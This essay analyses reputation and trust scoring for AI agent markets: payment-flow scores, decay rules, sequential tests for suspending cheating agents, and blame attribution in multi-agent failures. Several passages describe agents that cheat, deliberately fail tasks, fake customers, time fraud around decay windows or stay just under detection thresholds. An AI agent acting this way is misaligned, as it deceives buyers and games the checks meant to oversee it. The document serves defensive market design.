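Anduin applies maximum flow to x402 payments. It treats money spent as a sign of trust and needs no ratings. Ramji and colleagues developed it at Circle, which issues USDC, the stablecoin that most x402 payments use.

To rate an unfamiliar provider for a buyer, Anduin looks for three-link routes in which the buyer has paid a known provider, another customer has paid that provider, and that customer has also paid the unfamiliar one. The width of each link is the amount paid.

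Suppose the buyer has paid a known provider $4. One other customer has paid $8 to that provider and $8 to the unfamiliar one, and a second customer has paid $1 to each. There are three versions of the score:

- Strict flow is ordinary maximum flow. The buyer's own link carries only $4, so the score is 4.
- Summed flow works out each customer's contribution separately and adds them up. The first contributes 4 and the second contributes 1, so the score is 5.
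- Amplified flow widens the buyer's link in proportion to the number of customers who paid both providers. There are two, so the link carries $8 and the score is 8.

The looser versions exist because strict flow produces too many ties. When several providers can each receive all the flow that the buyer's own links can carry, they get the same score. In the tests, this left 78% of buyers with several tied providers.

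An attacker can create any number of fake customers and have them pay the attacker's own provider, losing only the fees. But those customers don't appear on any route until they have also paid a provider that the buyer already uses, and the attacker doesn't get that money back. If the attacker spends m dollars on such providers, the links into the attacker's group have a total width of m, so the attacker's provider can't score more than m under any of the three versions, however many fake customers it uses.

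### How well Anduin predicts, and what an attack costs

Ramji and colleagues built the payment network from 90 days of their 66 million payments. In the following 30 days, only 813 buyers paid an established provider they had never used before. For each of these buyers, each method ranked about 380 candidates, and the researchers checked how often the buyer's actual choice came first. They also calculated the cheapest way for a new, fake provider to rank first for all 813 buyers.

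| Ranking method | Actual choice ranked first | Cost of first place for all 813 | Cost of a top-25 place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of customers | 3.7% | $217,539 | $310 |
| Total spending by customers who share a provider with the buyer | 12.1% | $0.02 | $0.02 |
| Number of such customers (collaborative filtering) | 23.2% | $358 | $50 |
| Strict flow | 4.8% | $4,673 | $898 |
| Summed flow | 20.0% | $4,330 | $494 |
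| Amplified flow | 22.8% | $8,259 | $554 |

Collaborative filtering, the "customers who bought this also bought" method, predicted slightly better than amplified flow in this comparison, a difference of about three buyers. But it is 23 times cheaper to manipulate, because a fake customer counts fully after making a tiny payment to a provider the buyer knows.

The $8,259 is 20% of the $41,331 that the 813 buyers spent in 90 days, so an attacker who delivered nothing would have to capture that share of their spending to break even. Breaking even is easier if the attacker chooses targets. The largest buyer spent $12,612, and first place with that buyer alone costs $291 under amplified flow (2.3% of the buyer's spending) and $1.86 under collaborative filtering. Amplified flow's advantage over collaborative filtering shrinks to about eleven times if the attacker only needs a place in the top 25.

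These costs assume that the attacker gets nothing for the money, but the attacker has bought real data or services and may be able to use or resell them. A company that already spends thousands with popular providers could get some of this influence for free by having the same accounts also pay its own new provider.

The test also measures whether Anduin predicts buyers' choices, not whether those choices were wise. Ramji and colleagues removed payments from an address to itself, but linked accounts can pay one another from different addresses. Ling and colleagues found a lot of this kind of traffic in x402, so some of the 813 "choices" may not have been real purchases.

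### Where Anduin's guarantee stops

The proof assumes that the attacker owns none of the providers the buyer already uses. This assumption is hard to satisfy in a market where the typical purchase costs one cent, because an attacker can become one of those providers by first selling the buyer something genuine.

Suppose the buyer once spent $4 at a provider that the attacker owns. The attacker creates a hundred fake customers, and each pays $4 to that provider and $4 to the attacker's new one. The attacker gets all this money back and loses only the fees, which total $3.40 at the average of 1.7 cents per payment. The formulas for summed and amplified flow then give the new provider a score of at least 400. Strict flow would give it little more than 4, since the buyer's own link still limits the flow. Summed and amplified flow, the two versions that predict well, therefore lose their protection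 if a single provider known to the buyer is dishonest.

The proof also assumes that no honest buyer has ever paid the attacker's provider, because Ramji and colleagues count any such payment as a sign of genuine service. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover an agent that serves customers well for months and then starts cheating. That agent keeps the score its honest customers gave it until their payments become too old to count.

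Payments don't record complaints either. A buyer who pays for a worthless dataset raises the seller's score as much as a satisfied buyer does, and so in effect recommends the seller to others. About half of the buyer-provider pairs in the data had only one payment between them. Some of those buyers needed something only once and others may have been disappointed, but their payments look the same. The lack of complaints does protect honest agents from bad-mouthing, because nobody can post a negative payment.

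Repeat business is better evidence than the amount paid. When Ramji and colleagues counted the number of days on which a buyer had paid a provider, instead of the amount, amplified flow got its best result, ranking the right provider first for 25.5% of buyers. They left this version out of the main cost comparison because faking repeat business takes time as well as money, though a patient attacker could do it with one tiny payment a day.

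Anduin would work best alongside a record of failures. A buyer could use payments to decide whose reports to trust, then use those reports to judge the work. A complaint would count only if it came from a customer with real spending at providers the buyer also uses, which would make bad-mouthing expensive while still allowing complaints.

### New buyers, new sellers and the choice of starting points

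Anduin can't score providers for a buyer that has never bought anything, because it starts from the providers the buyer already knows. A new provider has no score for a given buyer until it wins a customer who shares a provider with that buyer. These newcomer dues can be severe, because buyers who rely on the rankings won't find the newcomer. New agents might have to advertise, sell below cost or get onto somebody's list.

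One purchase is enough to give a buyer a starting point, but most buyers have very little history. Of the 136,646 buyers in the 90-day network, only 3,656 bought anything in the next 30 days. Histories can also be misleading when several agents pay from one wallet, because a research agent may receive recommendations based on what a trading agent bought. Ramji and colleagues suggest giving each agent its own key under the shared account.

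New buyers are expected to begin with curated lists of approved providers. This gives considerable power to whoever writes the list, because a buyer's first purchases determine which other customers' spending counts. If a marketplace put its own services at the top, many buyers would start from the same few providers. An attacker would then know where to spend money to reach all those buyers at once.

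EigenTrust gives this power to the people who choose its pre-trusted participants. Kamvar and colleagues recommend choosing very few, perhaps the network's designers, because a single dishonest one would compromise the scores. Attackers can also gain a lot by winning the trust of an honest one. In the four-agent example, X and Y got 0.14 of all trust after X did one job for D. If X does four good jobs for A instead, A gives half its trust to X, and the pair gets 0.55.

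Keeping the pre-trusted group secret would make this harder. Kamvar and colleagues note that the pre-trusted users in their simulations rarely had the highest scores, so outsiders couldn't easily spot them. But secrecy also prevents agents from checking whether the group was chosen fairly. The choice matters because two honest agents that trade only with each other look exactly like X and Y in the second column of the table. If nobody connected to the pre-trusted group has dealt with them, they score zero however good their work is.

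Using several starting points from different parts of the market would reach more of these agents, but it would also give attackers more ways in. Buyers could also choose their own starting points, for instance by combining their purchase history with a list from an organisation they trust. Corrupting one list would then affect only the buyers who rely on it. However, an agent would have a different score for each buyer and no single score to show to a stranger.

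## Decay: how much old behaviour should count

Anduin excludes payments older than a set number of days. Every score needs some rule for how much old behaviour counts, even if the rule is to count everything forever. A good rule depends on how quickly agents change and on what operators will do once they know how long a failure counts.

### Three decay rules

A *fixed window* counts the latest W ratings equally and ignores the rest. It is easy to explain, but an agent's score can jump just because an old failure has dropped out of the window.

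*Exponential forgetting* gradually reduces the weight of old ratings. Each time a new rating arrives, the score keeps a fraction f of the old evidence, so a rating followed by k others has a weight of f^k. Gatta and colleagues' update rule works this way, with f equal to 1 − λ. When λ is 0.1, the latest seven ratings have about half the total weight.

The third rule combines forgetting with an estimate of how much evidence there is. Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, keep two totals for each agent, r for good outcomes and s for bad ones. The score is

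(r + 1)/(r + s + 2).

This is the estimated probability that the next task goes well, if every success rate seemed equally likely at the start. A newcomer has 0.5, and an agent with seven good outcomes and one bad one has 8/10. To add forgetting, the market multiplies both totals by f before it adds each new outcome:

r → f·r + 1 after a good outcome, s → f·s + 1 after a bad one.

Jøsang and Ismail give the example of an agent that receives 25 good ratings followed by 25 bad ones. Without forgetting, its score ends at 0.5, the same as a newcomer's. With a forgetting factor f of 0.9, its score reaches 0.91 after the good ratings, falls below 0.5 after seven bad ones and ends at 0.14.

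Forgetting also caps the score, because the two totals together can't exceed 1/(1 − f). When f is 0.9, that limit is 10, so even a flawless agent can't score above 11/12, or about 0.92. A market that used this f and required a score of at least 0.95 would exclude every agent.

Storj Labs (2022) use the beta rule with a forgetting factor to rate the computers in a file storage network. ElSalamouny and colleagues (2009) point out that the plain beta model assumes each participant has a fixed probability of success. Forgetting relaxes that assumption, but helps only if behaviour stays the same for a while between changes. If an agent's quality changes every few tasks, even its recent ratings are out of date.

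### Decay by transaction and decay by time

Jøsang and Ismail's formula reduces the weight of old evidence only when a new rating arrives. A market could instead reduce that weight as time passes, for example by halving both totals every 90 days.

The choice matters most for agents that are idle or very busy. An agent with 490 good outcomes and 10 bad ones has a beta score of 0.978. If it stops taking jobs, transaction decay leaves the score there indefinitely, even though the model behind the agent may have changed. With a 90-day half-life, the score falls to 0.95 after a year and 0.73 after two. It falls because the evidence fades while the constants in the beta formula stay fixed. A plain weighted average wouldn't change, because good and bad evidence fade at the same rate.

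| | Window of 1,000 tasks | Window of 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Agent with two tasks a week | almost ten years | about 9 tasks |
| Agent with 10,000 tasks a day | 2.4 hours | 300,000 tasks |

With the transaction window, the busy agent can push a bad morning's failures out of its score by the afternoon. With the calendar window, the slow agent's score is mostly noise, since one failure in nine tasks lowers it to 89%. The busy agent's monthly average responds too slowly. If the agent cheats for a whole day and fails 10% of its tasks instead of 2%, the month's failure rate rises only to about 2.3%.

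A market could drop a rating only once it is more than 30 days old and outside the agent's latest 1,000 tasks. Agents then couldn't push recent failures off their record by completing many tasks quickly, and slow agents would keep enough ratings to be judged by.

Jøsang and Ismail also suggest giving more weight to ratings from valuable transactions, so that trivial purchases can't dominate a score. But in their formula each new rating shrinks the old evidence by the same factor, f, regardless of its own weight. If f is 0.98, a hundred one-cent purchases would remove 87% of the weight of a failed $100 audit. Multiplying by f^w instead of f, where w is the weight of the new rating, would fix this. If an audit has a weight of 1 and a one-cent purchase has a weight of 0.0001, the hundred purchases would barely reduce the audit's weight.

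### Precision and speed

An agent that fails 2% of its tasks in the long run will show a somewhat different rate in any particular sample. The standard error, the typical size of this chance deviation, is √(0.02 × 0.98/n) over n tasks, or about 2 percentage points over 50 tasks and 0.4 over 1,000. A window of 50 tasks is therefore too short to distinguish a 2% agent from a 4% one, while a window of 1,000 is easily long enough.

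Suppose the failure rate jumps from 2% to 10%. After k tasks at the new rate, the average over a window of W tasks is 2 + 8k/W per cent. The average reaches 6%, halfway to the new rate, after 25 tasks if W is 50, by which time the agent has failed two or three customers. If W is 1,000, it takes 500 tasks and the agent has failed about 50.

This comparison slightly disadvantages the long window, which is precise enough that the market can trigger an alarm well below 6%. The next table sets the alarm threshold about three standard errors above 2% in both cases.

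| | 50 tasks | 1,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Failures that set off the alarm | 4 (8%) | 34 (3.4%) |
| Chance that an honest agent is at or above that level at a given moment | 1.8% | 0.25% |
| Tasks until a jump to 10% brings the average count to that level | 38 | 175 |
| Failures during that time | about 4 | about 18 |

With alarms set this way, the detection delay grows with the square root of the window's length, so making the window 20 times as long makes the delay less than five times as long.

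Exponential forgetting with f at 0.961 has the same standard error as the 50-task window, but it gets halfway to the new rate after 17 tasks instead of 25 because the newest ratings count most. However, about 14% of its weight stays on ratings from more than 50 tasks ago.

Short episodes are hard to see in a long window. If an agent cheats for 50 tasks and then stops, its failure rate over 1,000 tasks rises by only 0.4 points, which could easily be chance. The 50-task window shows the episode clearly, but only briefly. A market can use both, ranking agents on a long window and using a short one to decide when to look more closely.

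### Anduin's look-back test

Ramji and colleagues tested how far back Anduin should look when it recommends a provider. Payments inside the time window count fully, and those outside it are ignored. For each window, they ranked providers by amplified flow for the same 813 buyers. Pairwise accuracy in the table is the chance that the provider a buyer later chose ranked above another candidate picked at random, with ties counting as half.

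| Window | Candidates per buyer | Buyers whose choice was a candidate | Choice ranked first | Pairwise accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 days | 261 | 70.5% | 12.9% | 82.9% |
| 30 days | 304 | 83.4% | 24.7% | 86.0% |
| 45 days | 337 | 87.2% | 21.2% | 86.0% |
| 60 days | 356 | 88.4% | 21.5% | 86.3% |
| 75 days | 368 | 89.7% | 23.0% | 86.8% |
| 90 days | 381 | 90.7% | 22.8% | 86.9% |

A longer window includes more providers, so the right one is more often among them, but more providers also compete with it for first place. Ramji and colleagues recommend a window of 30 to 90 days.

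A 15-day window is clearly too short. Even when the buyer's choice was among the candidates, it ranked first only 18.3% of the time, compared with 29.6% for the 30-day window. The evidence for choosing 30 days over 90 is much weaker. The 30-day window ranked the buyer's choice first for about 15 more buyers, and the figures for the windows in between fall and then partly recover, which looks like noise. Pairwise accuracy was still rising at 90 days, the longest window tested, so a longer one might do better on that measure.

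These results are of little help in deciding how long a failure should count, because payments don't record failures. Ramji and colleagues also priced attacks only for the 90-day window. A shorter window would probably be cheaper to manipulate, because an attacker would have less honest spending to outbid.

### Why a permanent record stops deterring

The calculations so far treat an agent's behaviour as independent of the decay rule, but operators can read the rule and may plan around it.

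*Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations* (Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson, 2003) explains why a score that never drops old behaviour deters cheating less over time. In its model, a long-lived seller meets a series of buyers who each buy once. Buyers can see all past outcomes, but outcomes are noisy, so honest work sometimes turns out badly and cheating sometimes goes unnoticed. The seller is probably an ordinary one who cheats when it is profitable, but may be a *commitment type*, who is always honest.

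In an example from Cripps and colleagues, the seller earns 2 per round by dealing honestly with a trusting buyer, 3 by cheating one, and 1 once trust has broken down. Fudenberg and Levine had already shown that a sufficiently patient seller can average close to 2 by being taken for the commitment type. Cripps and colleagues proved that this reputation can't last indefinitely.

If buyers were sure that an ordinary seller would always imitate the commitment type, a bad outcome would not be evidence of the seller's type. It wouldn't reduce buyers' trust, so the seller would have no reason to be honest. An ordinary seller must therefore cheat at least some of the time, and over a long enough record buyers find out. As the record grows, each new outcome also changes buyers' beliefs less, so any single act of cheating barely reduces their trust.

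Without decay, the beta score has the same weakness. After 5,000 tasks with a 2% failure rate, one more failure lowers the score by 0.02 points out of 100. With f at 0.98, a failure lowers the same agent's score by about 1.9 points, however long it has been operating.

The theorem depends on noise in what buyers observe. If they could observe every action perfectly, one act of cheating would expose the seller, and a reputation could last forever. Some agent tasks, such as delivering a file by a deadline, come close to being perfectly observable. A security audit doesn't, because even a careful auditor misses things.

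Cripps and colleagues suggest that reputations last only if something keeps renewing buyers' uncertainty, such as a chance that the seller's type changes. Such changes are common in agent markets because operators keep replacing the models. This is a good reason to discount old evidence, even when the record is complete and accurate.

### Short records and cycles of cheating

Forgetting too quickly, on the other hand, lets cheaters clear their records. Liu and Skrzypacz, in *Limited Records and Reputation*, study buyers who can see only a seller's last K periods. After cheating, an opportunistic seller needs K honest periods to get a clean record, and then looks just like a seller who has never cheated.

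Buyers who can see the old offence know what kind of seller they face, yet they gradually trust the seller more. Their growing trust is rational because the seller has a reason to behave until the offence drops out of view. Liu and Skrzypacz call the result a "reputation bubble". The losses fall on later buyers, who see only the clean record.

The example market shows how long the record has to be. Suppose a visible episode of cheating halves an established agent's business until it drops out of the window. The cost to the operator is then

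50 × (1 − 0.99^K).

With a window K of 5 periods, the fraud costs the operator about 2.5, so a fraud that brings in 5 is profitable and the operator can repeat it every few periods. With K at 20, the cost is about 9. The window must be at least 11 periods to deter this fraud. Lengthening it beyond about 73 periods adds no deterrence, because the cost reaches 26 and the operator would rather take a new name.

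Unlike the buyers in Liu and Skrzypacz's model, buyers on ERC-8004 can see older history, because old entries stay public however a score weights them. A buyer about to hire a $10 million auditor should read those entries, but hardly anyone will do so for a one-cent purchase.

### Which window makes honesty pay

In *Optimal Windows for Aggregating Ratings in Electronic Marketplaces*, Aperjis and Johari (2010) model sellers whose score is their average rating over a fixed window of past transactions. They look for the window length that makes honesty a seller's best strategy under the widest range of conditions. Longer windows tend to make patient sellers more truthful but higher-quality sellers less so.

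Whether a longer window deters bad behaviour depends on how buyers respond to the score. If the score averages the last W transactions, one bad rating lowers it by 1/W for W transactions. If prices fall in proportion, the seller's total loss is the same for any W, but more of it arrives later when the window is long, which weakens deterrence. A longer window deters more if buyers react strongly to a small drop in the score, for instance by avoiding anyone without a perfect record, and if sellers care about sales far in the future.

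A long window also lets a good agent deliberately fail more tasks without losing buyers. Suppose buyers accept any agent with a success rate of at least 90%. An agent that normally fails 2% of its tasks can add four deliberate failures in a 50-task window and still qualify. In a 1,000-task window it can add 80, all in one burst.

*Motivational Ratings* (Hörner and Lambert, 2020) derives the rating that makes a worker try hardest, without assuming that the score has to be an average over a window. In the paper's model, the worker's output depends on ability, effort and luck, and employers pay in advance according to the output they expect. For an agent's operator, effort might mean paying for a better model or more computing time per task.

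Employers' uncertainty is what motivates the worker. In the simplest case, with two rounds of work and employers who see all output, first-round effort is

δ/(1 + 1/Σ),

where δ is the worker's discount factor and Σ measures uncertainty about ability relative to luck. The ideal effort is 1. With δ at 0.99, effort is about 0.5 when Σ is 1 but only 0.09 when Σ is 0.1. Once employers are nearly sure how able a worker is, extra effort does little to change their minds.

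The best rating in their longer-run model adds two running totals. The first is the most accurate estimate of current ability. The second weights past output so that it fades at the worker's own discount rate. Past output should therefore count for longer in a patient worker's rating than accuracy alone would require, while an impatient worker's rating should react quickly. With a discount factor of 0.99 per period, as in the example market, output in the second total would take about 69 periods to lose half its weight, but an operator who plans to retire an agent in ten periods needs a much faster reward.

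Old successes can even lower a worker's rating. If ability is stable and the worker is impatient, old output reveals a lot about ability but has little to do with present effort. Subtracting old output makes the rating depend more on effort. Some employers do something similar when they compare this year's results with last year's.

Hörner and Lambert assume a rater who acts in the public interest and sticks to the announced rule, and their results don't apply to rankings. A market whose main purpose is to help buyers pick the best agent should therefore give accuracy more weight than their formula does.

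### What a score should decay towards

When evidence fades with time, the beta score drifts towards 0.5, a newcomer's score. That is reasonable for an agent about which little is known, but it also lets a bad agent raise its score by not working. An agent with 5 good outcomes and 45 bad ones has a score of 0.12. With a 90-day half-life, its score rises to 0.26 after a year without work and 0.47 after two. An operator with several agents loses very little income by waiting, because the others can keep earning.

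Decay towards the market average is worse. If most agents score 0.95, a cheat that waits long enough ends up above an honest newcomer. Decay towards the agent's own long-run average avoids both problems, but the market must then keep that average permanently, including any false complaints in it.

Another option is to report separately how much evidence supports the score, without applying decay to the score itself. *ERC-8259*, a draft Ethereum standard for agent identity, reputation and security warnings, started without either feature. It adds or subtracts points on a scale from 0 to 1,000 and has no decay term. Contracts would allow agents scoring above 700 to act, restrict those between 300 and 700, and reject those below 300.

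In the discussion of the draft, a developer from Agent Health Monitor, a service that has scored about 20,000 agent wallets, objected that a score of 400 based on one observation would be treated the same as a score of 400 based on 200 observations. Agent Health Monitor gives each score a confidence level, from "high" to "insufficient". Another service, Vouch, labels its data "thin" or "rich". With labels like these, an idle agent could keep its score while its confidence level fell.

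The market still has to decide what an agent with "insufficient" evidence may do. If such an agent gets newcomer terms, a cheat can stay idle until it gets that label. It seems better to let good evidence fade with time and let bad evidence fade only as new, independently checked work replaces it. An idle cheat then keeps its bad record, though this works only if new names are hard to get.

### Separate rates for good and bad evidence

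The beta score makes it easy to use different values of f for the two totals. The table shows typical scores, out of 100, for honest and cheating agents in the example market after a long period of steady work.

| Share of old evidence kept per task | Honest agent (2% failures) | Cheating agent (10% failures) | Honest agent's loss from one failure | Tasks until a failure loses half its weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
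| 0.98 for both | 96.2 | 88.5 | 1.9 | 34 |
| 0.995 for both | 97.5 | 89.6 | 0.5 | 138 |
| 0.98 for good, 0.995 for bad | 90.9 | 68.7 | 1.8 | 138 |

If successes and failures both decay slowly, many old successes reduce the effect of each new failure. Making successes decay faster than failures means that a failure lowers the score at once and still counts for a long time. The operator then has to keep earning good evidence instead of relying on what an agent did a year ago.

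The score no longer estimates the success rate. An agent that succeeds 98% of the time scores 91, which buyers might misread. More seriously, a false complaint also lasts four times as long.

The market could limit that harm by making well-checked evidence fade more slowly, in line with the proposal by Chishti and colleagues, which gives no formula. A proven fraud might then count for years, while an unsupported complaint from a stranger would fade within weeks.

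### When the model behind an agent changes

A model update makes old evidence less relevant overnight, however recent it is. The *ERC-8259* draft would register a fingerprint of the model with each agent, and its author asked whether operators should be able to change it. One reply suggested the simplest answer, which is to make every new model start from scratch. The author then set out three possibilities:

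- The model never changes under a given identity.
- Upgrades are allowed, each version links to the one before, and the new version inherits part of the reputation.
- A major change creates an entirely new identity.

A full reset would make an agent start again as a newcomer after every improvement, so some operators would keep running an old model with known faults, and others would update without declaring it. Partial inheritance is therefore more attractive, but the discussion doesn't settle how much of the old score should carry over.

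In a beta score, the natural method is to multiply both totals by a carry-over share c. For the agent with 490 good outcomes and 10 bad ones, a c of 0.2 reduces the totals to 98 and 2, and the score hardly moves, from 0.978 to 0.971. But the new version's outcomes now affect the score more. If it fails 10 of its first 50 tasks, the score drops to 0.91, compared with 0.96 with the full totals.

The same rule helps an operator who has fixed a fault. An agent with 450 good outcomes and 50 bad ones has a score of 0.90. It would normally need about 520 good outcomes in a row to reach 0.95, but after the partial reset it needs about 120. Declaring an update doesn't raise the score by itself.

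The carry-over share c could depend on how similar the two versions are. A participant in the *ERC-8259* discussion asked whether one could rerun an agent's previous interactions on the new model to see what changes. If the two versions give nearly identical answers on a sample of past tasks, c can be close to 1. The operator shouldn't be able to choose the sample. This test would be difficult where past inputs are confidential or where a model gives different answers to the same question.

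Repeated updates also need a limit. With c at 0.2, three in a row would leave less than 1% of the old evidence, so an operator could erase nearly all of it by declaring trivial changes. The market could, for example, allow one reset per quarter. It could also apply resets only to evidence about the quality of work, since proven fraud belongs on the operator's record.

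## False penalties: when honest agents are marked down

An honest agent can lose reputation through bad luck, because someone blamed it for another agent's mistake, or because a rater lied. Decay rules treat every failure on an agent's record as real and as the agent's fault. Better statistics protect an agent from bad luck but do little against a lying rater, so each of these three causes needs its own remedy.

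### Bad luck

In the example market, honest agents fail 2% of their tasks and cheating agents fail 10%. Suppose the market counts each agent's failures at the end of every 50-task period and suspends any agent that has reached a set limit.

| | Limit of three failures | Limit of five failures |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of suspending a cheating agent in a given period | 89% | 57% |
| Chance of suspending an honest agent in a given period | 7.8% | 0.3% |
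| Honest agents suspended at least once in 20 periods of work | 80% | 6% |
| Average number of tasks before a cheating agent's suspension | 56 | 88 |

Raising the limit to five lets a cheating agent take on about 32 more tasks and fail about three more customers, but an honest agent then works for about 311 periods between suspensions instead of 13. That is a good trade for one-cent data sales, but perhaps not for audits of contracts that hold $10 million.

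Honest agents usually outnumber cheats, so even a rule that seems accurate can suspend more honest agents than cheats. In a market of 1,000 agents, 50 of which cheat, the limit of three suspends about 44 cheats and 75 honest agents in the first period. The limit of five suspends about 28 cheats and 3 honest agents.

These figures assume that all honest agents fail 2% of the time and that failures are independent. An honest agent that takes harder jobs and fails 4% of them reaches three failures in 32% of periods and five failures in 5% of periods. Failures can also come in clusters. If a data supplier goes down for an hour, an agent that relies on it may fail five jobs for a single reason.

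### Testing after every task

Counting failures by fixed periods also wastes information. With a limit of five failures per period, an agent that fails its last four tasks in one period and its first four in the next escapes suspension, despite eight failures in a row.

In the 1940s the statistician Abraham Wald developed a test that updates after every observation and stops once the evidence is strong enough. It compares how likely each outcome is for a cheating agent and for an honest one. A failure is five times as likely to come from the cheating agent, while a success is slightly more likely to come from the honest one. Taking logarithms turns these ratios into steps that the market can add up:

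failure: ln(0.10/0.02) = +1.609

success: ln(0.90/0.98) = −0.085

One failure therefore counts as much as about 19 successes, so the market can add 19 points for each failure and subtract 1 for each success.

Wald's formulas give the totals at which to stop. If α is the acceptable chance of suspending an honest agent and β the acceptable chance of clearing a cheat, the market suspends an agent when its total reaches ln((1 − β)/α) and clears it when the total falls to ln(β/(1 − α)). With α at 1% and β at 10%, these thresholds are 4.5 and −2.3, or about 53 and −27 points. The market then suspends an agent after three failures in a row and clears it after 27 successes in a row.

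With the rounded steps, Wald's test suspends 0.6% of honest agents and 90% of cheating ones. It needs 44 tasks on average to reach a verdict on an honest agent and 51 on a cheating one. The three-failure rule uses about as many tasks and catches about as many cheating agents, but it suspends 7.8% of honest agents. Wald's test does better because it stops early in clear cases and continues in doubtful ones.

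An agent that passes can still start cheating the next day. The market could simply let the total keep running, but an agent with 1,000 successes would then be at −1,000 and could fail 55 tasks in a row before its suspension. The *CUSUM* (cumulative sum) test, which the statistician E. S. Page proposed in 1954, prevents this by never letting the total fall below zero:

new total = max(0, old total + step).

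If the market suspends an agent when its total reaches 73, five failures within 27 tasks are enough to suspend it, and so are six within 47. The next table compares CUSUM with the fixed-period rules, assuming an agent's total is zero when it starts cheating.

| Rule | Tasks between suspensions of an honest agent | Tasks before a cheating agent's suspension |
|---|---|---|
| Three failures in a period | 640 | 56 |
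| CUSUM, limit of 60 | 5,200 | 56 |
| Five failures in a period | 15,600 | 88 |
| CUSUM, limit of 73 | 15,900 | 69 |

At the same speed as the three-failure rule, CUSUM suspends honest agents an eighth as often.

The test is weaker when an agent's failure rate differs from the two it was designed for. With the limit at 73, an agent that fails 5% of the time is suspended after about 330 tasks, so a careful cheat can delay suspension by staying near that rate. The test also suspends an honest agent with a 4% failure rate about once every 700 tasks. Setting the steps separately for each type of work would help. If honest auditors fail 15% of security audits and cheating ones fail 40%, a failed audit should add about 12 points and a successful one should subtract about 4. The market would then need failure rates for each type of work, which could come from the separate "reputation cards" that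 Chishti and colleagues propose.

### Which agent caused the failure

A job often passes through several agents. For a market report, one agent may find the data, another clean it, a third do the calculations and a fourth write the text. The buyer may know only that a figure in the report is wrong.

Suppose three honest agents and one cheating agent work as a team, and a mistake by any of them makes the job fail. About 15% of jobs fail. If the market counts each failure against all four, the three-failure rule suspends the whole team in 99% of periods. Suppose the market instead uses a tool that blames the right agent for a mistake 70% of the time and otherwise blames one of the others at random. Each honest agent is then blamed for failures in 2.8% of jobs, and the cheating agent in 7.6%. The rule suspends each honest agent in 16% of periods, compared with 7.8% if every mistake were traced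 correctly, and the cheating agent in 74%, compared with 89%.

An accuracy of 70% is close to what the best tools now achieve on real failures. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) collected 184 failures from 127 systems of cooperating agents. Three experts marked the decisive error in each failure, the earliest mistake whose correction would have led to success. Language models then tried to find that error from the logs. The best method for naming the responsible agent was right 53.5% of the time, and the best for naming the exact step was right 14.2%. The experts also found the work hard, spending 23 to 31 hours each and remaining unsure about 15–30% of their answers.

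The methods did better when their results were aggregated. On the logs of one system, all of them correctly identified the agent that caused the most failures. That is encouraging for a score that combines hundreds of cases, but it doesn't justify a heavy penalty based on a single case.

*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) improved on these results by mapping how later steps used earlier ones. In one example, an agent correctly retrieved a table of film rankings, but a second agent overlooked a film when comparing the table with another ranking, so the final answer was five shared films instead of six. Following the links back from that answer leads to the second agent. Depending on the language model, DeFA identified the right agent in 68.5–72.3% of the same 184 failures and the right step in 48.9–52.7%. On 89 runs from a newer benchmark, Who&When Pro, it identified the right agent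 in 75.3–85.4%.

The higher figures may be misleading. Who&When Pro consists of successful runs that its makers turned into failures by inserting an error (*ReCast*, 2026). *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) found that inserted errors can be recognizable from their wording. In two of the benchmark's systems, a simple word-based classifier found 95–100% of the faulty steps by reading each step's reasoning in isolation. On another benchmark, a similar classifier found 66% of inserted errors but only 20% of natural ones, while GPT-4.1, an older language model, found 48% of inserted errors and 55% of natural ones.

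Accuracy also depends on how much of the log is available. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested attribution on 220 failures. With complete records, including each agent's instructions and inputs, the paper's standard method identified the right agent 66% of the time and the right step 30% of the time. With only the agents' outputs, those figures fell to 54% and 17%. A counterparty in an open market can often see only the outputs, so an honest agent may be able to clear itself only by disclosing instructions that its operator or client wants to keep private.

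### When there is no single culprit

Some disagreements about blame would remain even with perfect logs. Suppose one agent invents a fact and a fact-checking agent misses it. Chen and colleagues blame the checker, because the job could still have succeeded until the check failed. Another reviewer might reasonably blame the agent that invented the fact.

*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) had three experts mark every step they considered a cause of failure. The experts disagreed about which step caused the failure in up to about 60% of cases. Agreement is higher on some kinds of work. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) asked annotators to identify the critical error in each failed run and measured their agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement was 0.91 on one set of agent tasks and 0.67 on another with longer, code-heavy runs.

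A failure may also be nobody's fault. Du and Chen (2026), in *Audita*, simulated accidents without a culprit and asked a language model to assign responsibility. The model blamed someone in every run, even though the instructions allowed it to answer "none". A market that sends every failed job to such a judge will penalise agents even for failures that nobody caused.

Du and Chen's own system, Audita, separates involvement from culpability. Each agent has duties that the system registers in advance, such as checking a total before passing it on. An agent is involved if the harm depended on what it did, but culpable only if its own signed messages also show that it broke a duty. In the simulated accidents without a culprit, Audita blamed nobody.

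When Du and Chen kept the facts the same and changed only the standard of conduct, the verdict on culpability changed in about 70% of cases. Agents should therefore agree before a job starts on who checks what. Du and Chen also proved that if agents can make honest errors while following their duties, no standard that relies on the record alone can both clear every agent that followed its duties and catch every wrong output that caused harm.

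When the evidence is unclear, a market can name several suspects instead of one. *RecordRoute* (2026) mentions "conformal" methods, which mark a region of the log calibrated to contain the error in a chosen share of cases. *Conformal Agent Error Attribution* (2026) tests this approach on the 184 failures and on mathematical problems with inserted errors. If the region includes steps by more than one agent, the market could record the failure without penalising anyone.

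### Disputed handovers and manipulated agents

Signatures settle only some disputes between agents. *Attacks and Defenses in Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems* (Laws, Lazou and colleagues, 2026) studies jobs that agents pass along a chain in signed messages. If an agent rejects a message because the signature is invalid, an auditor can't tell whether the sender sent a bad message or the receiver is lying. Settling this would take a trusted third party that sees every message, so the paper's method flags both agents and relies on reputation to distinguish honest agents from dishonest ones over time.

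Suppose a faulty agent has 20 partners and ten of its handovers go wrong. It collects ten flags, while its partners get half a flag each on average. The method works less well if the faulty agent makes all ten false accusations against one competitor, because both then end up with ten flags. If ten accomplices each accuse the competitor once, the victim gets ten flags and each accomplice only one. Laws and colleagues rule out this last case by assuming that malicious agents don't collude.

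Their auditor, which also uses a language model to look for misconduct in correctly signed messages, identified the culprit in 98% of attacks. But its instructions state that an attack has occurred and that at most one agent is malicious, so the result doesn't show how often it would accuse an honest agent after an ordinary failure.

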